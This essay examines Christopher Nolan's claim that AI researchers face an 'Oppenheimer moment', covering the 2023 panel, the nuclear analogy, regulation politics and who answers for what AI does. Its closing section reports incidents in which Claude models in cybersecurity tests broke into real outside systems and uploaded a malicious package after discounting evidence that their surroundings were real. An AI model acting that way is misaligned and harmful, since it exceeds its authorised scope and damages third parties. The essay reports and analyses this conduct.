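# Christopher Nolan on AI researchers' "Oppenheimer moment"

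## Nolan, his film and the New York panel of July 2023

On 15 July 2023, six days before *Oppenheimer* opened in cinemas, its director, Christopher Nolan, told an audience in New York that leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) "literally refer to this right now as their Oppenheimer moment". The Verge, whose reporter attended, quoted the remark in *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley*. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. An "Oppenheimer moment", as Nolan used the term, is the point at which the makers of a powerful technology must face what it may do and their responsibilities to the world. Nolan himself spoke that evening of accountability, meaning that the people who build, program or deploy a system should answer for what it does.

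### Nolan and Oppenheimer

Nolan, the son of an English father and an American mother, grew up in Britain and has worked in Hollywood for more than two decades. His first feature, *Following* (1998), cost very little to make. *Memento* (2000) made him well known, and the success of three Batman films between 2005 and 2012 helped him make expensive films from his own ideas. Some of his films centre on a decision about whether to use a technology. In *The Dark Knight* (2008), Batman turns a whole city's mobile phones into a surveillance device, over the objections of the colleague who has to operate it. *Tenet* (2020) is about a weapon from the future whose inventor came to regret it and hid the parts.

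*Oppenheimer* reached a far larger audience than one would expect of a three-hour film about a physicist. It had a budget of $100 million and took in about $1 billion worldwide, according to *Christopher Nolan*, an interview the British Film Institute published in January 2024. In March 2024 the film won seven Oscars, including best picture and best director for Nolan.

Oppenheimer studied at Harvard, Cambridge and Göttingen. In the 1930s he built up theoretical physics at Berkeley, where he moved in left-wing circles that included Communists. During the Second World War he directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme to build an atomic bomb. His team exploded the first one in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. About three weeks later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The attacks killed as many as 200,000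 people, according to WNYC's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*, a write-up of Nolan's interview with the US public broadcaster NPR.

After the war Oppenheimer argued that an international authority should control atomic energy, and he opposed developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Mecklin (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project veterans, recounts that in 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower cut him off from secret material. Oppenheimer challenged the suspension of his security clearance, but in 1954, after 19 days of hearings, a board refused to restore it, which ended his government career. Mecklin attributes the decision to his opposition to the hydrogen bomb rather than to any disloyalty. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, US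 energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the board's decision, saying the process had been flawed.

### How Nolan came to the subject

Nolan traces his interest in Oppenheimer to the nuclear fears of his early teens. He told Mecklin that the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was at its height in England in the early 1980s, and that nuclear war was his and his friends' biggest fear. He thinks he first came across Oppenheimer's name in Sting's song "Russians". He gave a starker account to Maria Streshinsky (2023) in *The Apocalyptic Optimism of Christopher Nolan*, an interview published that June in the technology magazine WIRED. He told her that at 13, he and his friends were convinced they would die in a nuclear holocaust.

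Sometime in the following decades, he learned that the Los Alamos scientists had gone ahead with the Trinity test without being able to completely rule out that it would ignite the atmosphere, and he referred to this in the dialogue of *Tenet*. When the shoot ended, Robert Pattinson, one of the film's stars, gave him a book of Oppenheimer's postwar speeches. Nolan told Mecklin that in them he saw clever people trying to build an intellectual framework for an entirely new danger. The producer Charles Roven then suggested *American Prometheus*, the 2005 biography of Oppenheimer by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin. Nolan based his script on it and wrote in the first person so that the audience would see events through Oppenheimer's eyes.

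AI had little to do with any of this. Nolan had finished shooting before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and when he spoke to Mecklin in May 2023 the subject never came up. The film's purpose, so far as he admitted to one, was to remind people of the danger of nuclear weapons. When he was starting the script, one of his teenage sons had told him that nobody really worried about them any more. But Nolan had drawn a wider parallel between the bomb and other new technologies before the publicity tour. He told Streshinsky that he had used the bomb in *Tenet* because it was the best analogy he knew for releasing a new technology into the world without thinking.

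### The evening at the Whitby Hotel

Universal Pictures and Syncopy, Nolan's production company, held the New York screening to mark the next day's anniversary of the Trinity test. *Christopher Nolan Tells the Story of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an account by Universal's owner, Comcast, lists the people who joined Nolan afterwards: Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory; the theoretical physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne; and Bird, the surviving author of *American Prometheus*. Chuck Todd, then the host of NBC's political programme *Meet the Press*, moderated. Thorne, a Nobel laureate, had advised Nolan on *Interstellar* and had attended Oppenheimer's seminars as a student. Most of the audience at the Whitby Hotel were scientists, and The Verge's reporter heard them chuckle at the film's jokes about physicists' egos. Nobody on the stage worked on AI, so none of the other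 speakers could confirm or correct what Nolan said about AI researchers.

The panel appears to have taken place on Saturday 15 July 2023. NBCUniversal News Group's *Exclusive Interviews with Sens. Tammy Duckworth & Dan Sullivan This Sunday* (2023), a programme notice of Friday 14 July, advertised excerpts from a panel with Nolan that Saturday, to be shown on Sunday's *Meet the Press*. CGTN's *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023) has a photograph of the panel with the same date. Quartz gives the date as 17 July, which cannot be right, because The Verge described the event as having happened "yesterday" in an article that its editors were already correcting that morning. Quartz is also wrong to place members of the cast on the panel, since the organisers' own list of speakers includes no actors.

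Much of the conversation concerned the bomb, and the speakers argued briefly over whether nuclear deterrence has worked. Josh Weiss, who attended for two of NBCUniversal's websites, reports in *Christopher Nolan Wants Oppenheimer To Leave Audiences With “Tremendously Troubling Questions”* that Rovelli said Oppenheimer's insistence on international cooperation deserved more discussion. Weiss's companion piece for SYFY WIRE, *Christopher Nolan*, quotes Bird's hope that the film would start a conversation about scientists as public intellectuals who advise the rest of society.

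Towards the end, Todd asked what Nolan wanted Silicon Valley to take from the film. Nolan answered, "the concept of accountability". He complained that companies had thrown around the word "algorithm" for 15 years while declining to take responsibility for what their algorithms did. He found the same habit terrifying when applied to AI, especially because he expected AI systems to end up in charge of nuclear weapons.

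The remark about researchers seems to have answered a different question. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*, drawing on the trade paper Variety, reports that Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as their understanding of quantum physics and the atom grew. Nolan said he hoped so and gave the AI researchers as an example. By this account, he brought them up himself to show that Oppenheimer's life still has something to teach. The reports also differ on his wording. Variety has the researchers "looking to history" for their responsibilities, while The Verge and Weiss both heard "his story", meaning Oppenheimer's. Nolan used "his story" in other interviews that month, so the reporters in the room probably heard him correctly. If so, he made a narrower claim than the one Variety printed, because he was describing researchers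 who were studying one man's life.

Todd then asked whether Silicon Valley was thinking that way. "They say that they do," Nolan replied. He chuckled and added that it was helpful that the matter was at least being discussed. He hoped the thinking would continue, though he did not claim that Oppenheimer's story offered easy answers.

What "they" say in Nolan's reply depends on which report one follows. Emanuel Levy's *Hollywood 2023* (2023), a film critic's page that apparently reproduces Variety's article, includes a second half of Todd's question, asking whether Nolan thought that people in Silicon Valley "say that this is an Oppenheimer moment." The reply to that question may confirm only that people use the phrase, whereas after the shorter question in The Verge, it means that people in Silicon Valley claim to be thinking about their responsibilities. In both versions, Nolan vouched for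 what people in the industry say, not for what they do. Levy's page also records a pause before he answered, which fits with his having just accused technology companies of dodging responsibility.

### Did AI researchers make the comparison?

Nolan repeated the line often, and its scope changed from one interview to the next. Caroline Thayer's *'Oppenheimer' director Christopher Nolan says AI in film carries ‘responsibilities’* quotes him telling Fox News, apparently a day before the panel, about "a lot of the AI researchers I talk to". At the Whitby Hotel he referred to "the leading researchers in the field". In an AFP interview, published by NDTV on 20 July 2023 as *Oppenheimer Is A "Warning" To The World On AI*, he said "artificial intelligence researchers" with no qualifier, and on NPR he said "a lot of the researchers in AI". Speaking to the BFI in January 2024, he said only "some AI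 researchers".

Nolan named nobody in any of these interviews. A few private conversations would be enough to support "some", but "the leading researchers" describes the top of a whole field, and the only support he offered for that was his own acquaintance with the field.

Other people had made the comparison before the panel. Streshinsky went to see Nolan because people had been likening the present to the mid-1940s "over and over", in the office, in meetings and wherever technology came up. That is good evidence of a mood among those who follow the industry, but weaker evidence of what its researchers thought. Streshinsky also told Nolan about a session on generative AI at that year's TED conference in Vancouver, where many of the speakers had mentioned the atomic bomb or nuclear weapons. The last speaker, a technologist from Los Alamos who spoke about AI weapons, was evidently Alexandr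 Wang, a prominent figure in AI and the founder of the data company Scale AI. In *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, Wang (2023) recalled growing up in the bomb's birthplace as the child of two scientists at the laboratory. He invoked the Manhattan Project as a race to win again, arguing that the country quickest to build a new technology into its armed forces wins and that the United States was falling behind.

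Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had drawn the parallel as early as 2019, and he too had something other than responsibility in mind. According to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023), which relays a New York Times profile, Altman described the Manhattan Project as "on the scale of OpenAI" and as the level of ambition the company aspired to. He also paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, which, if taken as a lesson from Oppenheimer's life, is a reason to continue the work.

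Geoffrey Hinton used to invoke Oppenheimer in much the same way. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Cade Metz (2023) reports that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially harmful, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer, saying that when something is "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. He no longer says so, and he told Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton is only one researcher, though a leading one, and he had compared his own conduct to Oppenheimer's well before Nolan's film came out.

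The closest match to Nolan's account is a report published four days before the panel, Kevin Roose's (2023) *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. Roose spent several weeks inside Anthropic, an AI company of about 160 people founded by former OpenAI employees who thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Some of the staff compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers "weighing moral choices" about a technology that might change the world for good or ill. A favourite book in the office was *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a 1986 history of the Manhattan Project. The staff were building some of the most advanced AI systems of the day, and those who invoked Oppenheimer did so in the way Nolan described, while talking to a journalist who had no film to promote. But Roose attributed the comparison only to some of the staff, and Anthropic was unusual because,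 by his account, its employees worried about catastrophe much more than the rest of an already worried industry.

No AI researcher uses the words "Oppenheimer moment" in any of these accounts. Quartz credits Alan Cooper, an American software engineer who gave a keynote speech under that title in Australia in February 2018, with first applying them to AI. Cooper meant the moment when designers discover that others have put their well-meant product to bad use, which comes later, and with more regret, than the moment of choice Nolan had in mind. Quartz also reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the phrase about AI in June 2023, and that several technology experts had taken it up since Nolan began publicising his film the year before. The comparison was an obvious one for a researcher who met the director of *Oppenheimer* in 2023 and wanted to talk about AI, so Nolan's own film may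 have prompted some of what he heard.

After the panel, it is even harder to tell who got the idea from whom. Later that month Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, used the phrase in the title of a New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*. According to Fortune's summary (2023), Karp thought worries about AI were reasonable but wanted development to continue because an arms race was already under way. In September a magazine profile, *The Oppenheimer of Our Age* (Weil, 2023), applied the label to Altman. The label was still in use in June 2026, when RealClearBooks published a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of AI titled *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026).

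In August 2023 the organiser of a private screening of *Oppenheimer*, with many AI workers in the audience, asked Michael Nielsen to introduce the film and comment on its connection to AI. Nielsen had worked on AI and, in the late 1990s, at Los Alamos, though not on weapons. The talk, *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023), opened with a senior employee of a well-known AI start-up whom Nielsen had met at a party, and who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 50%. Asked why they worked on it, the employee said that in the meantime they got to have a nice house and car. Nielsen thought that people who work on AI while fearing it are in roughly the same position as the participants in the Manhattan Project, and urged the audience to study the very different choices those participants made.

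## How far the comparison with the atomic bomb holds

Nolan's comparison starts with the Trinity test. The scientists went ahead with it even though they could not rule out igniting the atmosphere, and once they had succeeded, nobody could take the knowledge back. He compared this to toothpaste that won't go back in the tube, and told Mecklin that no one in history had faced such a responsibility. He thought the AI researchers he described in New York faced a similar one, for a technology that may have unintended consequences.

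### Did the Trinity test put the world at risk?

The fear of igniting the atmosphere dates from a meeting at Berkeley in 1942. The physicist Edward Teller, who was already thinking about a fusion bomb, asked whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The heat from that fusion would cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country by train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely.

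Accounts differ on how much doubt remained by July 1945 about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 conversation that Horgan (2023) reproduces in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, and said his only worry at the test had been that the bomb would fail to go off. But Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan added to the article, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down concerns that had lingered in 1945. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) comes closer to Nolan's version. It points out that the scientists could not declare ignition impossible because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

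The year after the test, Teller and two colleagues made a fuller calculation. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with what the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater, so the fire would go out. By Wellerstein's reading, the margin was narrowest at tens of billions of degrees, where losses still exceeded gains by a factor of about 1.6. That is far hotter than the few million degrees to which a bomb heats the air. In the 1950s, measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

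Nolan is right, then, that theory had not completely settled the question, but he goes too far in saying that the scientists had found "a small statistical possibility" of ending life on Earth. Their calculation came out heavily against ignition, though some of the data were missing. Odds of slightly less than one in three million appear in a 1959 interview with Compton, but according to Bethe, Compton had never seen the calculations. The film also has Oppenheimer take the problem to Einstein instead of Compton. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A Manhattan Project historian comments on ‘Oppenheimer’* (2023) objects to that scene, which shows what would have been a serious breach of security, and criticizes the film for making too much of the ignition debate.

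On this evidence, the Los Alamos scientists look more careful than Nolan portrays them, which weakens the parallel with AI. They could use known physics to calculate whether their worst fear was justified. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, and the start-up employee who told Nielsen that the chance of human extinction was about 50% was giving a personal guess. In another respect, the parallel is closer than Nolan suggests. Wiescher and Langanke report that the fear of ignition lasted throughout the weapons test programme because each more powerful bomb reduced the estimated safety margin. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles. AI developers also face the question of catastrophic risk again with each more capable model.

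### What Nolan takes from Oppenheimer's later career

After the war, Oppenheimer believed that scientists, as the experts, would have to work out how to regulate atomic power. He called for "candor". Nolan told Streshinsky that as the hydrogen bomb programme got going, Oppenheimer gave speeches saying that he wished he could tell the public what he knew, and that countries would have to share information to avoid destroying the world. He expected the United Nations to have real power. Nolan said that Oppenheimer was practical and worked from inside the establishment, "but he still got crushed".

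Oppenheimer had come to these views late. The historian Jennet Conant, whose grandfather was a senior adviser to the Manhattan Project, recounts the change in a 2023 essay for Alta that accepts the parallel with AI. In June 1945 Oppenheimer wrote to the secretary of war that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb would raise. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to circulate a petition to the government, Oppenheimer forbade him to distribute it at Los Alamos. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory had already set out their own objections in the Franck Report, which predicted an arms race and proposed demonstrating the bomb to Japan before using it. Within a month of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Oppenheimer regretted his stand and began pressing for international control.

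The bomb is an odd example of unintended consequences, because its makers built it to destroy and some of them had predicted the arms race in writing before the first test. Oppenheimer's life is more useful for understanding what scientists owe the world once colleagues have warned them, as AI researchers now have been. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm inside the industry after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, with researchers there and at OpenAI warning of the risks. Within days, leaders of the top AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026).

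Whether such warnings achieve anything depends on how much influence the makers have. Nolan thinks the government was never going to let scientists play the role Oppenheimer wanted. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, a computer scientist's notes on the history of the project, partly supports this view. The US government trusted the physicists enough to approve the bomb mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, yet it spied on them because it distrusted their politics. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece published on 4 December, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

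Both readings can be true of different years. The government needed the scientists to get a bomb until the summer of 1945, and after that it could do without Oppenheimer. Conant warns AI's leaders that Washington quickly dispensed with his advice once it had his invention. Oppenheimer used his influence when most of it had gone. If influence over AI follows the same pattern, researchers will have the most before they hand over what they have built.

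### The differences Nolan concedes

Nolan qualified the comparison more than most headlines did. "It's not the same," he told Streshinsky, just before calling it the best analogy. He also put the atomic bomb "in a class of its own" among technologies that have changed and endangered the world.

Nolan saw a fundamental difference in the origins of the two technologies. The physicists kept telling the government that fission was a fact of nature, which they had not created and could not hide, and that others were bound to find it. Nolan thought it would be very hard to say this of AI, though he was sure some people would. Altman had in effect already done so in 2019, when he remarked that technology happens because it is possible. The difference is real, and to the extent that Nolan is right, AI's makers have less of an excuse than Oppenheimer had. But it is smaller than Nolan makes it. Fission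 occurs in nature, but turning it into a bomb took a government and, by Nolan's recollection, about 500,000 people. One could also argue that AI researchers have discovered something, since nobody designed the abilities that appear when a large network trains on enough data.

Nolan also said that making an atomic bomb is such a massive physical process that a country doing it is still easy to spot, which offers some reassurance that the world can manage the danger. He added, "I don't think any of this applies to AI."

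That now looks wrong for the largest AI systems. One H100, a chip widely used to train AI, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. A big data centre holds many thousands of these chips, and satellites can detect the building, its waste heat and the power lines that feed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find any facility that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The supply of chips is also easy to monitor, because only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced ones.

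Nolan's doubts hold up better for smaller sites, which satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI that located the buildings housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large facilities, and it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but millions remain unaccounted for or only loosely attributed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, searching for hidden sites will become unworkable before other methods of enforcement do.

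An inspector also learns less from finding a data centre than from finding an enrichment plant. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors have a clear threshold to watch. AI has no such threshold, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. When a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it, even if the data centre where it was trained is easy to find.

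### Critics of the comparison

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. States built the bomb, whereas in 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. They would rather governments agree on how to behave than try to restrict the technology, and cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted what warships did without limiting the ships themselves. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has the bomb or does not, while an advantage in AI is a matter of degree.

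One general answer to this kind of criticism comes from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. It argues that a historical analogy can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. Nolan's comparison is simpler to defend because he was talking about the conscience of the people who make a technology, not proposing a non-proliferation treaty for AI. Someone is still responsible for AI when it is privately owned, even though ownership changes who that is.

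A different complaint is that the comparison flatters the AI industry. A contributor to AI and Faith calls it "preposterous" to liken Altman to Oppenheimer. The contributor argues that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew exactly what they were trying to build, while AI companies cannot define the general intelligence they are pursuing. The contributor adds that the bomb's makers were trying to prevent a catastrophe. That is true of how the project began, but work at Los Alamos sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A comparison to Oppenheimer's position that summer, when the original reason for the project was gone, is less flattering.

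*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, objects that talk of nuclear war distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading disinformation and deepening political division. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, because the damage would spread from one connected system to another. The objection applies to much of the publicity about an "Oppenheimer moment" but less to Nolan, who mainly complained that companies already use algorithms to avoid responsibility.

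Gibbons (2026), the most recent of these critics, worries about how governments use the analogy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons observes that the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of others. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials who talk this way borrow the urgency of 1942 from Oppenheimer's story but omit the regret. Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning about concentrated power. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly solitary decision to release a model, although any harm would come later, through the people who use it.

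### Whose Oppenheimer moment?

Since 2023 other speakers have used the phrase about people other than scientists. At a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* reports that he also warned that time for preventive action was running out. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* reports that the closing summary, delivered to an audience from more than 140 countries, repeated the phrase. Schallenberg wanted the governments he was addressing to negotiate rules before the weapons spread.

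In *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, an article for The Nation, Klare (2025) defines the moment as one when "senior officials" unleash a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or adopting rigorous safeguards. He places President Trump's on 23 July 2025, with the release of an AI Action Plan meant to clear obstacles for the industry. Klare counts Oppenheimer among the officials, as the head of a laboratory who chose to press on. This is a fair description of his job in 1945, but it leaves out what Nolan found in the story, a maker who later turns against what he made.

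The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, published an essay on 16 March 2026 that also applies the phrase to AI. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in 1945, when a private company, McBombalds, phones to say it has two atomic bombs in stock. Truman wants to buy them. Oppenheimer, the company's chief, offers a demonstration in an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over cities. McBombalds would keep its own arsenal and the power to turn the switch off.

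Torenberg's target is Anthropic, which was reluctant to give the US government the access it wanted to Anthropic's AI. If AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, Torenberg argues, then a private company holds something like a nuclear weapon and is bargaining with an elected government over its use. He grants that the right answer is not obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to military use must explain who else should have the power. This is a good question that few people who use the phrase ask. But the story depends on a product with a single use. Anthropic sells a general tool, and refusing some uses of it is more ordinary than withholding the bomb from Truman. Torenberg also says the choice of whether to build such systems is already over, a conclusion that suits his interests as an investor in them.

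Galloway used almost the same image six months later but drew a different conclusion. He asked whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He objects to a few companies taking the profits while the public carries the risk. Both writers start from a privately owned bomb, which suggests that the historical parallel is weakest on ownership. A commentator in the South China Morning Post also focused on ownership in December 2025, writing that Washington owned the Manhattan Project but has become a "mere tenant" in its new AI programme with the technology companies.

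### The film as a lesson

Just after *Oppenheimer* opened, Altman posted that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that". Elon Musk agreed, as NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* reports. Many people made fun of the post. *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists* (2023), on the physics blog 4gravitons, called it a bit unrealistic to expect inspiration from a film about a man who builds a terrible weapon and is hounded for it. One offhand post is weak evidence of what Altman thought about his responsibilities. Still, the best-known person in AI was judging the film as a recruitment tool a week after Nolan had said what he hoped Silicon Valley would take from it.

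Nolan has been inconsistent about whether the film is supposed to teach anything. The French news agency AFP reported that he called it a "warning" to the world on AI. Yet he told Mecklin that he does not make films to send a message, though in the same conversation he spoke of reminding people about nuclear weapons. In November 2023 he told Ross Andersen, in *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*, an interview for The Atlantic, that his films are "not didactic". He most likely set out to make a drama about the bomb and accepted the warning about AI afterwards, when interviewers asked for one.

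People concerned about nuclear weapons have criticised *Oppenheimer* as a lesson even on its own subject. The historian Richard Rhodes told Nevala-Lee that the film had to some degree smoothed over the difficult parts of Oppenheimer's character. Physics Today's *Beyond the cinematic feat* says it romanticises the work and underplays the scientists' agency, and warns that young researchers may conclude that they can build weapons for the sake of science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Is Christopher Nolan still telling the story of Oppenheimer in The Odyssey?*, written after the release of his 2026 film, says that *Oppenheimer* never clearly shows what happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and never gives its hero a clear reckoning with his guilt. In the later film, Odysseus does reckon with his guilt and comes to see the Trojan Horse, his most famous victory, as the act he is least able to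 live with.

If NTI is right, *Oppenheimer* is a poor guide to the accountability that Nolan wanted Silicon Valley to learn from it. The only formal judgement Oppenheimer faced, at the 1954 hearings, was not about the deaths at Hiroshima. In the film, Truman is the one who claims responsibility for them. He tells Oppenheimer that the Japanese care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it, and throws him out. Nolan probably did not mean the audience to side with the president, but Torenberg opens his essay with that scene.

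## Who answers for what AI does, from algorithms to nuclear weapons

Nolan set out his argument about responsibility most fully in the WIRED interview with Streshinsky. He starts from the view that companies already use algorithms, and now AI, to evade responsibility for their actions. A firm that says its algorithm set a price explains how it made the decision but talks as if somebody else had made it.

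Nolan said that people who endorse the view that AI is all-powerful also endorse the view that it can relieve them of responsibility, "militarily, socioeconomically, whatever". He thought the biggest danger was that we attribute "godlike characteristics" to AI and so abdicate our responsibility. He compared this to making false idols, in which people mould something in their own image and then claim godlike powers for having done so. Exaggerating AI's power also helps to sell it. Nolan cited a Los Angeles Times article that, as he recalled, described OpenAI's warnings as a sales pitch, because everyone wants a product that may be too dangerous to release. He added that he did believe there was a real danger.

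Nolan proposed treating AI as a tool and holding the person who uses it responsible. He was optimistic about AI on those terms. He said that giving it the status of a human being, as the law at some point did with corporations, would cause "huge problems."

A company is a legal person, so an injured customer can sue it without first working out which employee was at fault. But the same arrangement usually protects shareholders from losing more than they invested. An AI system with legal personhood would own nothing unless someone gave it money, so it could shield its owners from liability and leave the victim unable to collect damages. Pope Leo XIV has since taken a position close to Nolan's. Catholic World News reported in October 2026 that he told AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility.

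Nolan offered no examples of companies hiding behind algorithms. The Verge supplied some, including Meta's part in the genocide in Myanmar, but wrote that after an algorithm does something terrible, the company usually apologises and then keeps the algorithm. Such a company accepts the blame in words, so accountability in Nolan's sense has to involve more than an admission.

### Technology leaders who ask for regulation

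When Streshinsky mentioned calls for an international agency to govern AI, Nolan said asking for regulation was technology companies' oldest political trick. He said Mark Zuckerberg had been asking for it for years, as had Sam Bankman-Fried at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Nolan thought they asked because they knew that elected officials "can't possibly understand these issues". He thought the duty lay with the inventors, and found it "very disingenuous" of them to say that they needed to be regulated. He blamed a system that encourages companies to get around government rules, and did not think the people in Silicon Valley were terrible.

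Oppenheimer also wanted political authorities to control what he had made, so this charge is odd coming from someone who admires him. But he argued for a specific policy, international control, while a company that asks for "regulation" may have no specific policy in mind. A fair test is what the company does when a legislature proposes an actual rule.

Early evidence supported Nolan's view. In September 2023 the US Senate opened a series of closed-door AI Insight Forums with a session for technology executives, including Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk. Musk told reporters the industry needed a referee. Senator Josh Hawley said executives support regulation in concept but balk at specific proposals, according to Communications Daily (2023). Fortune (2023) also noted that the guests' companies had continuously lobbied against technology regulation.

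The companies' later conduct is more mixed. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI models, but the following year OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European arrangements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the act.

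It is therefore fair to call some of the industry "disingenuous", but not Anthropic, at least over SB 53. Nolan was also too pessimistic about politicians, since two state legislatures understood the subject well enough to write binding laws. California's is in force and New York's soon will be. But those laws mostly require disclosure, and neither gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue its developer.

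On 15 November 2023, the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists alarmed by the bomb, gave Nolan a Public Service Award in Washington for bringing the nuclear threat back into public discussion. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young received awards the same evening for their work on the CHIPS and Science Act. Schumer left for a late vote, while Young, a Republican from Indiana, stayed for a fireside chat on emerging global threats (Federation of American Scientists, 2023). Andersen, who watched the ceremony, writes that Nolan "briefly jousted" with Young onstage about AI regulation.

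Andersen does not say what they disagreed about, and the Federation's account omits the exchange. They may have argued over whether Congress was up to the job, though this is only a guess from what each man said elsewhere. Young had helped to organise the Insight Forums, which were meant to educate senators about AI. Later that month he said he was encouraged and "a little surprised" by how much senators of both parties agreed, as The Hill's *Young says labor issues could lead to bipartisan disagreements on AI regulation* reports. Nolan had told Streshinsky that such people could not hope to understand AI.

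### When nobody gave the order

Calling AI a tool is harder when it does something its user doesn't want. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

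Nobody had ordered an attack on a real company, but it is not hard to say who should answer for one. Anthropic trained the models, other people designed tests that involved breaking into computers, and somebody left the connection open. "Tool" is a poor word for a system that can misjudge whether its surroundings are real, but Nolan's conclusion does not depend on that word. The law often holds employers responsible for what their employees do without orders, and dog owners responsible for harm their dogs cause.

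More seriously, the responsible person may not be the user. In WIRED, Nolan put the responsibility on whoever wields the tool. At the New York panel, he widened this to the person "wielding, programming, putting AI into use". These may be three people in three different organisations. The wider version fits the Claude incidents better, but it also lets each of them blame the others.

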